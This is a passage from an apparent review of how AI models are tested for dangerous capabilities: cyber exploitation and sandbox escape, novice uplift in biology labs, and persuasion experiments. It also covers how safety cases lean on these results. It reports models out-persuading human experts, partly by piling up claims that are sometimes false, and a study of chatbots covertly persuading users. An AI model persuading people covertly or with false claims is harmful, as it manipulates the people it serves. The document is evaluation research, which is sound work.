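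noze reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. This is well above the 17% for Mythos Preview in May, though the two companies may not have run the test in the same way. If about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, Astra exploited roughly two thirds of those.

Unlike the two Firefox tests, an expert-led assessment of Astra kept the browser's sandbox in place. OpenAI reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

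Astra may still be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, compared with 39.0% for exploiting recent flaws in Chrome's engine. But SEC-bench Pro uses older flaws, some of which may have been in Astra's training data, so the 46-point difference is not a fair measure of any gap. A better test would use the same recent flaws for both tasks. It would withhold each flaw's description and repair when testing whether the model can find it, and supply both when testing whether the model can exploit it.

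## Biology: answering questions and doing laboratory work

A computer can check an exploit in minutes, so cyber testers can run hundreds of attempts. Laboratory work takes someone days or weeks to do by hand, and no responsible tester would let a novice make anything dangerous. Most biological tests of AI models have therefore consisted of questions, and the few laboratory trials have used harmless materials in place of dangerous ones.

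### Beating virologists on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test is a standard example of a question-based test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, it consists of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 expert virologists. The questions are meant to test know-how that textbooks leave out. METR reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

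Chow reported the result for TIME in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The headline is misleading because no model had worked in a laboratory. The models had picked out correct statements about laboratory problems, which is recognition. The virologists were also answering questions, so the test compared people and models on the kind of task models do best.

Critics had objected to such inferences before the test existed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for threat models of how an AI model would raise the risk of physical harm, and for experiments with proper controls and realistic conditions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the tests that eight AI companies used. The most common were publicly described question sets, and models had quickly reached the top of the scale on all of them, including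 those designed to measure practical laboratory skill. Epoch AI found it hard to tell what this meant for the risk, since the questions nearly always leave out many complications of real work. Turner's long review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), is also mainly about the distance between test scores and real-world risk.

As long as models did badly on question tests, developers could use the scores to support an inability argument. Once models outscored the experts, developers needed evidence about what people could do with a model's help.

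### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gathered some of that evidence without a laboratory. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use a choice of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

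The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference. The uplift is still large: after statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times the original level.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Experts working without models scored 22.2%. The strict marking helps explain the low expert score. Each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it identifies every correct statement and no others. If a question had five statements and a person judged each one independently, the three scores would correspond to judging a single statement correctly about 55%, 77% and 74% of the time. On each statement, novices with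 only the internet would do little better than chance, and novices with models would do only slightly better than experts. As with the ten-step tasks discussed earlier, requiring several correct judgments makes moderate differences in accuracy look much larger.

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them is fair only where novices had a similar amount of time. Novices with models also outscored experts on a test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower on one about molecular biology, 25.3% to 32.5%.

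On that molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult models. Models alone also did better on most of the other tests. Most novices tried to check the models' answers, but someone who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one, or pick the wrong one when two models disagree. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with its help, even before any laboratory work begins.

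Novices did not benefit from models on one task, a long virology design problem, where they scored 58.2% with the internet and 53.4% with models. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a problem of finding information into one of reading it. Some refusals and a missing section of the instructions make the result harder to interpret, but the explanation is plausible. If it's right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from locating the right source.

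The written and multiple-choice results come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. This controls for differences in ability between the two conditions, but results from ten people are weak evidence of what novices in general can do. Zhang and colleagues describe whether the uplift carries over to a physical laboratory as an urgent and open question.

### The Active Site trial

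A research group called Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomized controlled trial, in which chance decided which participants got the models. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They came to a laboratory near Boston for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

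Seventy-six of the participants could use the ordinary internet, including YouTube, but no AI. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen conversations for dangerous content. The trial therefore came close to testing the models without safeguards, as an inability argument requires.

The five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus and other safe materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out a method, choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Staff graded each sample pass or fail without knowing which group it came from.

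The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping cells alive and growing, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with models did so, or 5.2%, against five of the 76 without, or 6.6%. Hong and colleagues give most of the results for single tasks as ratios and differences, which imply these success rates:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
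|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately (preparatory) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest is for growing cells, where an advantage this large would occur about 6% of the time if models made no difference. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so this one result is only suggestive. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

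Success was concentrated in a few people. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 3% of the group with models and 2% of the other group would have done both. In fact, 5.2% and 6.6% did both and also grew cells. Participants who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is a problem for a safety case that describes its attacker as an average novice, because the most able and persistent novices matter most.

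### What nine completions can rule out

A group of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), who had not seen the results, expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for a larger difference, 18.8% against 40.4%. Because so few participants finished, the trial had much less statistical power than intended.

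Under the trial's conditions, the result rules out the 27% forecast for people with models. If their true completion rate were 27%, four or fewer completions among 77 people would happen about once in a million trials. A rate between 2% and 13% fits the result much better.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about whether models helped. The ratio between the two completion rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that if models really had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

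A developer who cites the trial as showing "no uplift" is therefore claiming more than the trial found, which was "no uplift detected". For an inability argument, the upper end of the interval matters more than the middle. In the risk formula that Anterola and colleagues use, a 2.6-fold rise in the chance of success means a 2.6-fold rise in risk, even if the number of people making an attempt stays the same.

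Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the statistical model is right, the true value lies in this range with 95% probability.) The estimated probability that AI models help at all is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a test planned in advance. It still makes a very large effect unlikely, and the best guess is a modest benefit.

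Partial progress shows the same pattern. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people with models than without reached 21 of them. This count exaggerates the evidence for a benefit because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also reached the first three, so an early lead gets counted several times. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that did not reach statistical significance.

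*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory whose results also leaned towards uplift. Three of five people with ChatGPT completed the three-day process on their first attempt, against one of five with the internet alone. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If ChatGPT had made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, dividing them randomly into two equal groups would still put at least three of the four in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the control group had more than the internet. The pilot's observations are more useful than its success counts. For example, an early version used ChatGPT with vision and speech, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment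 did not have.

The Active Site trial could overstate or understate the danger. The work was easier than a real attempt because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never required anyone to combine the steps into a single process. But participants could not ask another person for help or study at home. They had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. METR points out, in a post by someone who helped run the trial, that such experiments measure a model's ability together with people's ability to use it, and that many people learn slowly.

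### A gap that was partly in the wrong place

The trial seemed to reveal a wide gap between giving good advice and helping someone carry it out. Models that outscored virologists had barely helped novices in the laboratory, and tacit knowledge was the obvious explanation. Participants who had models also seemed to lose faith in them, rating them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Over the same period, participants without models came to think that models would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if novices need to see a technique done.

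The DNA task appeared to offer particularly clean evidence. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and decide how to join them, which needs only a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people made the right product. On those numbers, almost everyone who requested materials knew what to do, but only about one in five of them succeeded in the laboratory.

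Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND. They found that many of the "correct" requests were for several pieces of DNA that included the right ones. Success depended on which pieces people then used. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method.

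| People with models, DNA task | Original coding | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a correct choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those who chose correctly | 21% | 41% |

In the original coding, laboratory work accounts for 44 of the 48 failures after a request. According to the notebooks, 31 of the 48 came from a plan that could not have worked, which leaves 17 for laboratory work. Most of the apparent failures to execute were therefore failures to choose correctly, which had looked like correct choices because the standard for choosing was too generous. It was like giving a student credit for ticking the correct box along with several others on a multiple-choice question, which the Virology Capabilities Test would not do.

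The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. People who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work, and nobody knows how well the others would have done with a sound plan. The new coding may also inflate the figure because it uses each person's last attempt. Someone who began with the right pieces, failed through clumsiness and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly. If this happened often, the hands-on success rate was lower than 41%.

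The mistakes also can't all be blamed on the models, since participants could ignore good advice or ask for it badly. But Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task. People with models submitted their first request sooner than people without, but were no more likely to get it right. They could also have a sample sequenced and learn within a day whether the product was right, but if it was wrong, a novice who trusted the plan might still blame their technique.

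If all 60 people had received and followed a correct plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. That is 32% of the group with models, compared with the 18% of the internet group who actually finished. This calculation is deliberately optimistic, but it shows how better advice could turn a result of no uplift into a substantial one without any change in manual skill.

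Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 get several important things right that the models in the trial got wrong, and that the older models coped much worse with badly written questions. This undermines premise 5 of a safety case, that the inability lasts for as long as anyone relies on it. A developer who attributed the 2025 result to novices' lack of practical skill would have expected the protection to outlast several generations of models, because a better model doesn't improve anyone's dexterity. But if novices also lacked good advice, the next model could supply it. The evidence about the 2026 models covers only their advice, and the trial would have to be run again to show how much more often novices succeed with it.

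The reanalysis also suggests that testers who want to know whether knowledge or skill is the obstacle should record what people did at each step. The Los Alamos researchers recommend also splitting the process into segments, so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next with supplied materials. In the DNA task, that would mean giving the correct plan to everyone who had chosen wrongly. Their success rate would show directly how much of the failure came from the manual work.

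### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

All this is consistent with practical skill being a lasting barrier. Even at 41%, more than half of those with a workable plan failed at a fairly routine task in a well-equipped laboratory with materials at hand. The Los Alamos researchers think that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main obstacle for an untrained person, and that describing a dangerous design is far easier than carrying it out. Professional scientists seem to face a similar difficulty. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This evidence is indirect, because a tool that does little to speed up a skilled scientist may still help a beginner who would otherwise be stuck.

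Jia and colleagues at SecureBio reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. They note that people use the term for expert judgment that could be written down but usually hasn't been, for physical skills such as a steady hand, and for knowledge divided among the members of a group. They argue that these categories explain why knowledge is hard to pass on, but not how long a newcomer needs to acquire it, which is what matters for security.

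They therefore rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques are the quickest, and diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes the longest. Carrying out a whole procedure in the right order and recognizing common problems each take weeks to months, while adjusting a procedure to new equipment or conditions takes months to years. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier to novices, but they object to counting ordinary laboratory competence as part of it because they believe the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills.

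They argue that such skills are within reach, citing the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still in high school, who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. This shows that many people can learn laboratory work when taught. It's weaker evidence that a person could learn it alone and in secret, without a supervisor to notice mistakes.

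The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, and its results partly support each side. Of the people with only the internet, 55% managed to grow cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. This task was supposed to be hard for a novice because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Assembling DNA and producing the virus turned out to be much harder than expected. For the DNA task, most of the trouble recorded in the notebooks was in planning, at least among people with models.

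The trial was also short. Eight weeks of half-days came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. On SecureBio's scale, that is around the minimum for learning to carry out a whole procedure, so the results apply to people who have just started. An attacker with a year to practice might get well past the stage at which most of these volunteers stopped, with or without a model.

Much of the disagreement is about which skills the harmful task requires. If it needs only routine skills, a patient person can learn them, so a safety case can't rely on this barrier for long. If it requires working out why a poorly documented procedure keeps failing, the barrier is years of experience, and the developer has to ask whether the model can substitute for that experience. A developer who cites only "tacit knowledge" has not identified the missing skill or tested whether a model supplies it.

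### Testing judgment in newer models

Some tests from 2026 try to measure this kind of judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 real decisions from the records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that existed at the time and must choose the next step. A marker then checks its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

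The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents generally interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. This resembles the behavior of the models that could spot a mistake in a science question when asked about it but overlooked it when asked for a solution. An expert could provide such a hint but a novice probably couldn't, so the same model might help experts much more than novices, even though experts need less help.

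The 41% doesn't measure how often the agents were wrong, because the criteria follow one laboratory's decision and a sensible alternative may lose marks. Each agent also attempted each task only once, which leaves a margin of error of roughly seven or eight points either way.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a related test in November 2026, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw results from routine experiments. Earlier tests often used charts and images selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work often involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. A model that does well on the new tasks would be more useful for troubleshooting than one that only does well on quizzes. But interpreting results is still recognition or verification, and someone has to act on the interpretation.

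None of this replaces trials with people, and there have been few. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported at the end of 2025 that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Writing a protocol is still a step short of executing it. The institute also said that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, which is evidence against the view that novices can't do such work. But their success counts as uplift only if they do better than similar people without a model, and some people without a model also succeeded in the Active Site trial.

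The Active Site trial also doesn't show how much models help experts. Its participants had almost no experience, and a trained biologist could give a model better questions and catch more of its errors. In a discussion of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum response to the trial, one commenter suggests that randomly dividing about 100 experts would be enough to measure uplift, even if their abilities varied widely. Whether 100 is enough depends on the size of the effect. If half of the experts succeeded without a model and 70% succeeded with one, a trial with 50 in each group would detect the difference only about two times in three.

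### Keeping a trial up to date

Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The results appeared in February 2026, half a year after the last session, and the reanalysis took until November. At that point, Rodriguez and colleagues still described studies with more advanced models as future work. A developer citing the trial to support a current model would be relying on evidence from models more than a year older.

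METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to interpret the quicker question tests in between. According to the post, finding people who can organize a trial is harder than finding the money. This trial occupied a team of four for over a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions.

A repeat would have a clearer baseline, because forecasters no longer have to guess how often novices succeed without a model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift. The likelihood would rise much less than the uplift, presumably because many outbreaks would not depend on a novice's laboratory skills, but a doubling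 is still a large increase to accept in a safety case.

Half-yearly trials also leave months in which a developer has to rely on old results. METR considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still tighten the safeguards after a bad result. The developer can't do that for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

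## Persuasion: judging arguments and changing minds

A model can try to change someone's mind just by writing to them, without a laboratory. Researchers can test this safely by choosing a harmless topic and asking people what they think before and after the attempt. In such experiments, models have changed opinions more than expert human persuaders did. Yet when researchers showed models replies from a debating forum and asked which ones had changed the reader's mind, the models did only slightly better than chance. If both results hold for the same models, those models are better at persuading people than at recognizing what persuades them. This is the opposite of the gap a developer needs to argue that a model knows about a harm but can't cause it.

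### Models against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. Relative to that group, the human persuaders shifted opinion by these amounts:

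| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. In the second experiment, 43 of them came back for coaching. They practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

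The researchers then restricted the AI to human speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second. Under the restriction, it averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, much like a debater, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This result helps explain where the AI's advantage comes from, but it does little to reduce concern about misuse, since an attacker has no reason to slow a model down.

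The fourth experiment measured behavior. Volunteers talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was about three times as large, though the sums were very small.

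Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

Models also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

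### Guessing which reply worked

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these marks to test recognition. They made 3,016 pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. They showed the replies one at a time to eight models and asked each model to play the poster and say whether the reply had changed its view.

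The models were wrong 41.1% to 46.1% of the time, where coin flips would be wrong 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues report the results as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two judges that corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance if each answered at random but kept the same proportion of yes answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Half of the replies in this test were successful, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5 however often a model answers yes. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters 58.9% of the time, so its kappa is (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.079.

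Some models approved replies far too readily. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite approved 84% of the successful replies but also 75% of the unsuccessful ones. GLM-4.7 was much stricter, approving 38% and 27%. A standard statistical correction for how readily a model approves replies suggests that either model, shown a successful and an unsuccessful reply together, would pick the successful one only about 59% of the time. The correction is needed because a model that can distinguish the better of two replies could still score badly by approving both.

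The models' verdicts depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more skeptical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict under both wordings for only 41% of the replies.

The models also favored replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, so they seem to share some errors in judging what persuades people.

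### Naming a technique and spotting manipulation

Predicting whether an argument will persuade someone depends on the reader as well as the text. Two other recognition tasks, naming the persuasive technique an argument uses and noticing that it is manipulative or machine-written, depend mostly on the text.

Models can be fairly good at identifying broad persuasion techniques. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 mark whether each forum reply appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. The model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.57 and 0.74, compared with 0.66 between the annotators). But results vary with the model and the material. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), GPT-4 and a human annotator had a kappa of only 0.33 when labeling similar strategies in conversations about donating to charity.

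Finer distinctions are hard even for trained people. Annotators for *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) labeled 25 techniques in parliamentary debates and social media posts. They had trouble with straw man arguments, which distort an opponent's position, because a reader has to remember what the opponent actually said. If people disagree about the right label, a model's low score may partly reflect that disagreement.

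*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot persuasive text. It introduces Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 machine-written texts in six languages. Four models paraphrased persuasive passages written by people, rewrote them to be more forceful or more subtle, or wrote new ones from a one-sentence summary. The same four models then tried to tell persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones.

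How well models detected persuasive text depended heavily on how it was written. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector flags most of the persuasive texts and few of the others. On passages from English news articles, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 when people wrote the persuasive text, 0.90 when models wrote it freely from a summary, and 0.40 when models rewrote the passages to be subtly persuasive. Across all the English tests, subtle rewriting lowered scores by an average of 20%.

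A detector that flagged every text would score 0.67 on these tests, because half of the texts in each were persuasive. On human-written ChangeMyView texts, the four models did no better than that, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67. This test may be unfair, because every conversation on that forum involves someone trying to change the poster's mind.

Failures to detect the subtle texts are also harder to interpret, because nobody measured whether those texts still changed minds. Human annotators judged only a sample of the generated texts, and found that nearly all of them were persuasive and followed the instructions. If the rewriting removed most of the persuasive force, failing to detect the subtle versions matters little. If it didn't, filters that rely on such models will miss the manipulation that readers are also least likely to notice, which would weaken the defenders' argument.

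Telling whether a machine wrote an argument may be easier than telling whether the argument will persuade. Modzelewski and colleagues found that machine-written persuasion had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than human persuasion. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports that models rely mainly on logic and evidence, while people rely more on emotion and social pressure. This difference might also help detectors. But a detector can use such habits to identify the author without measuring whether the argument will work.

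### Is the gap really reversed?

No model appears in both the persuasion experiments and the forum test. The closest pair is GPT-5.4, which Hackenburg and colleagues used as one of their persuaders, and GPT-5.5, the best judge in the forum test. Because the models differ, these results can only suggest a reversed gap.

The two results also rest on different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with people, while Chen and colleagues compared models' predictions with actual outcomes and did not test how well people predict which replies will succeed. If people are also right only 60% of the time, the best model judges persuasion about as well as a person does. Models would still be better at persuading than at judging, relative to people, but their low kappa would mostly reflect how hard the task is. Testing for the generative AI paradox, in which models write better than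 they judge by human standards, requires comparing models with people on both tasks.

Noisy labels are another possible explanation. A reply counts as unsuccessful if the poster didn't mark it, even if it began an exchange that later changed the poster's mind. However, about 41% of the labels would have to be wrong for a perfect judge to score only 58.9%, so noise seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Missing information may be a bigger problem. The same reply can persuade one person and bore another who has heard the argument before, and the post often doesn't reveal whether its author has heard it.

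A persuader in a conversation can also use the other person's replies. Jaipersaud and colleagues took 50 complete, machine-written conversations and checked GPT-4's judgments of whether persuasion had succeeded against the actual outcomes, finding a kappa of 0.80. The last message usually revealed the outcome, so this was much easier than predicting a reaction. But a model may need only this easier ability to persuade someone, because it can make an argument, read the response and try another.

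A fairer test would use recorded conversations in which researchers had measured the change in opinion. The model that wrote the messages and a group of people would each pick which of two conversations had changed opinion more, without seeing the final ratings. Until someone runs such a test, the reversed gap is plausible but unproven.

There is better support for the narrower conclusion that a low score on predicting persuasion is poor evidence that a model can't persuade. A developer might assume that judging arguments is an easier version of making them, and so use the forum test as a convenient proxy. GPT-5.5 would then seem almost unable to persuade, although an earlier version was among the models that were more persuasive than people.

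### Persuading by volume

A model might persuade people without being able to tell what persuades them, simply by making more arguments. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Readers' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

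Suppose that each claim has an independent 5% chance of persuading a particular reader. The chance that at least one would work is 14% with three claims, 46% with 12 and 85% with 37. The persuader wouldn't need to know which one would work. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this explanation and two others. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish between the three explanations.

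Persuasiveness probably depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making four or five. They still tied with a restricted AI that made about 12, so they may have chosen or presented their claims better. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers estimated that people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though the uncertainty range just included zero (−0.1 to 3.0).

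The models also had help with strategy. The researchers told them to concentrate on providing information because an earlier set of experiments had found that this worked best. In those experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. They compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

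| Change | Effect on the shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the reader | +0.4 points |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) |
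| Having a second model choose each reply, with open models as writers | +2.3 points |
| The same, with commercial models as writers | +0.6 points |

A safety case that tracked only model size would miss much of the risk. The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differed only in post-training, yet their results differed by more than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

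Several of these results fit the idea that models can persuade without much insight into their readers. Personal information about the reader helped little. Drawing out the person's views before arguing and appealing to their moral values both depend on understanding the person, and both did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts did best, but it lowered the share of accurate claims made by the newer GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a side effect, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

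The second model in the table is evidence that judgment still helps. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies, and this scoring model picked the one it rated highest. The method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. The small model could already write more persuasive replies than it usually sent, and the scoring model closed part of that gap by choosing among its drafts. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

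On this evidence, a model can persuade well with only a rough sense of what works, as long as it can quickly produce many relevant claims and is told to do so. But the number of claims was not randomized, and the changes that raised it also altered the conversations in other ways.

### When another model plays the audience

Researchers can't ethically let a model actually cheat or deceive members of the public, so they often test the more dangerous kinds of persuasion with another model as the target or the judge. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine such tests and ran them on the same 15 models. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last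 on another.

Refusals explained part of the disagreement between tests. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, and the more capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, so a model could look like a poor persuader because it refused. Scoring refusals as zero is reasonable for assessing the model as released, but not for an inability argument. But refusals lowered the agreement between tests by only about a quarter, so most of the disagreement has other causes.

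The forum results are another reason for caution, because a model that misjudges what changes people's minds may reward the wrong arguments when it plays the audience. Adding more model judges won't necessarily fix this, since models agree with one another more than with people.

A developer who judges a model's arguments by their logic could underestimate how convincing they seem to ordinary readers. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) generated 192 debates between people and models. Models dominated when members of the public judged which side was more persuasive. When a program decided the winner by formal rules of argument, models did substantially worse and people remained competitive.

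### Persuasion nobody asked for

In all the experiments with people described so far, participants had agreed to discuss a topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot that people use for everyday tasks quietly tries to change their minds. They built a chatbot service and let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for another eight weeks.

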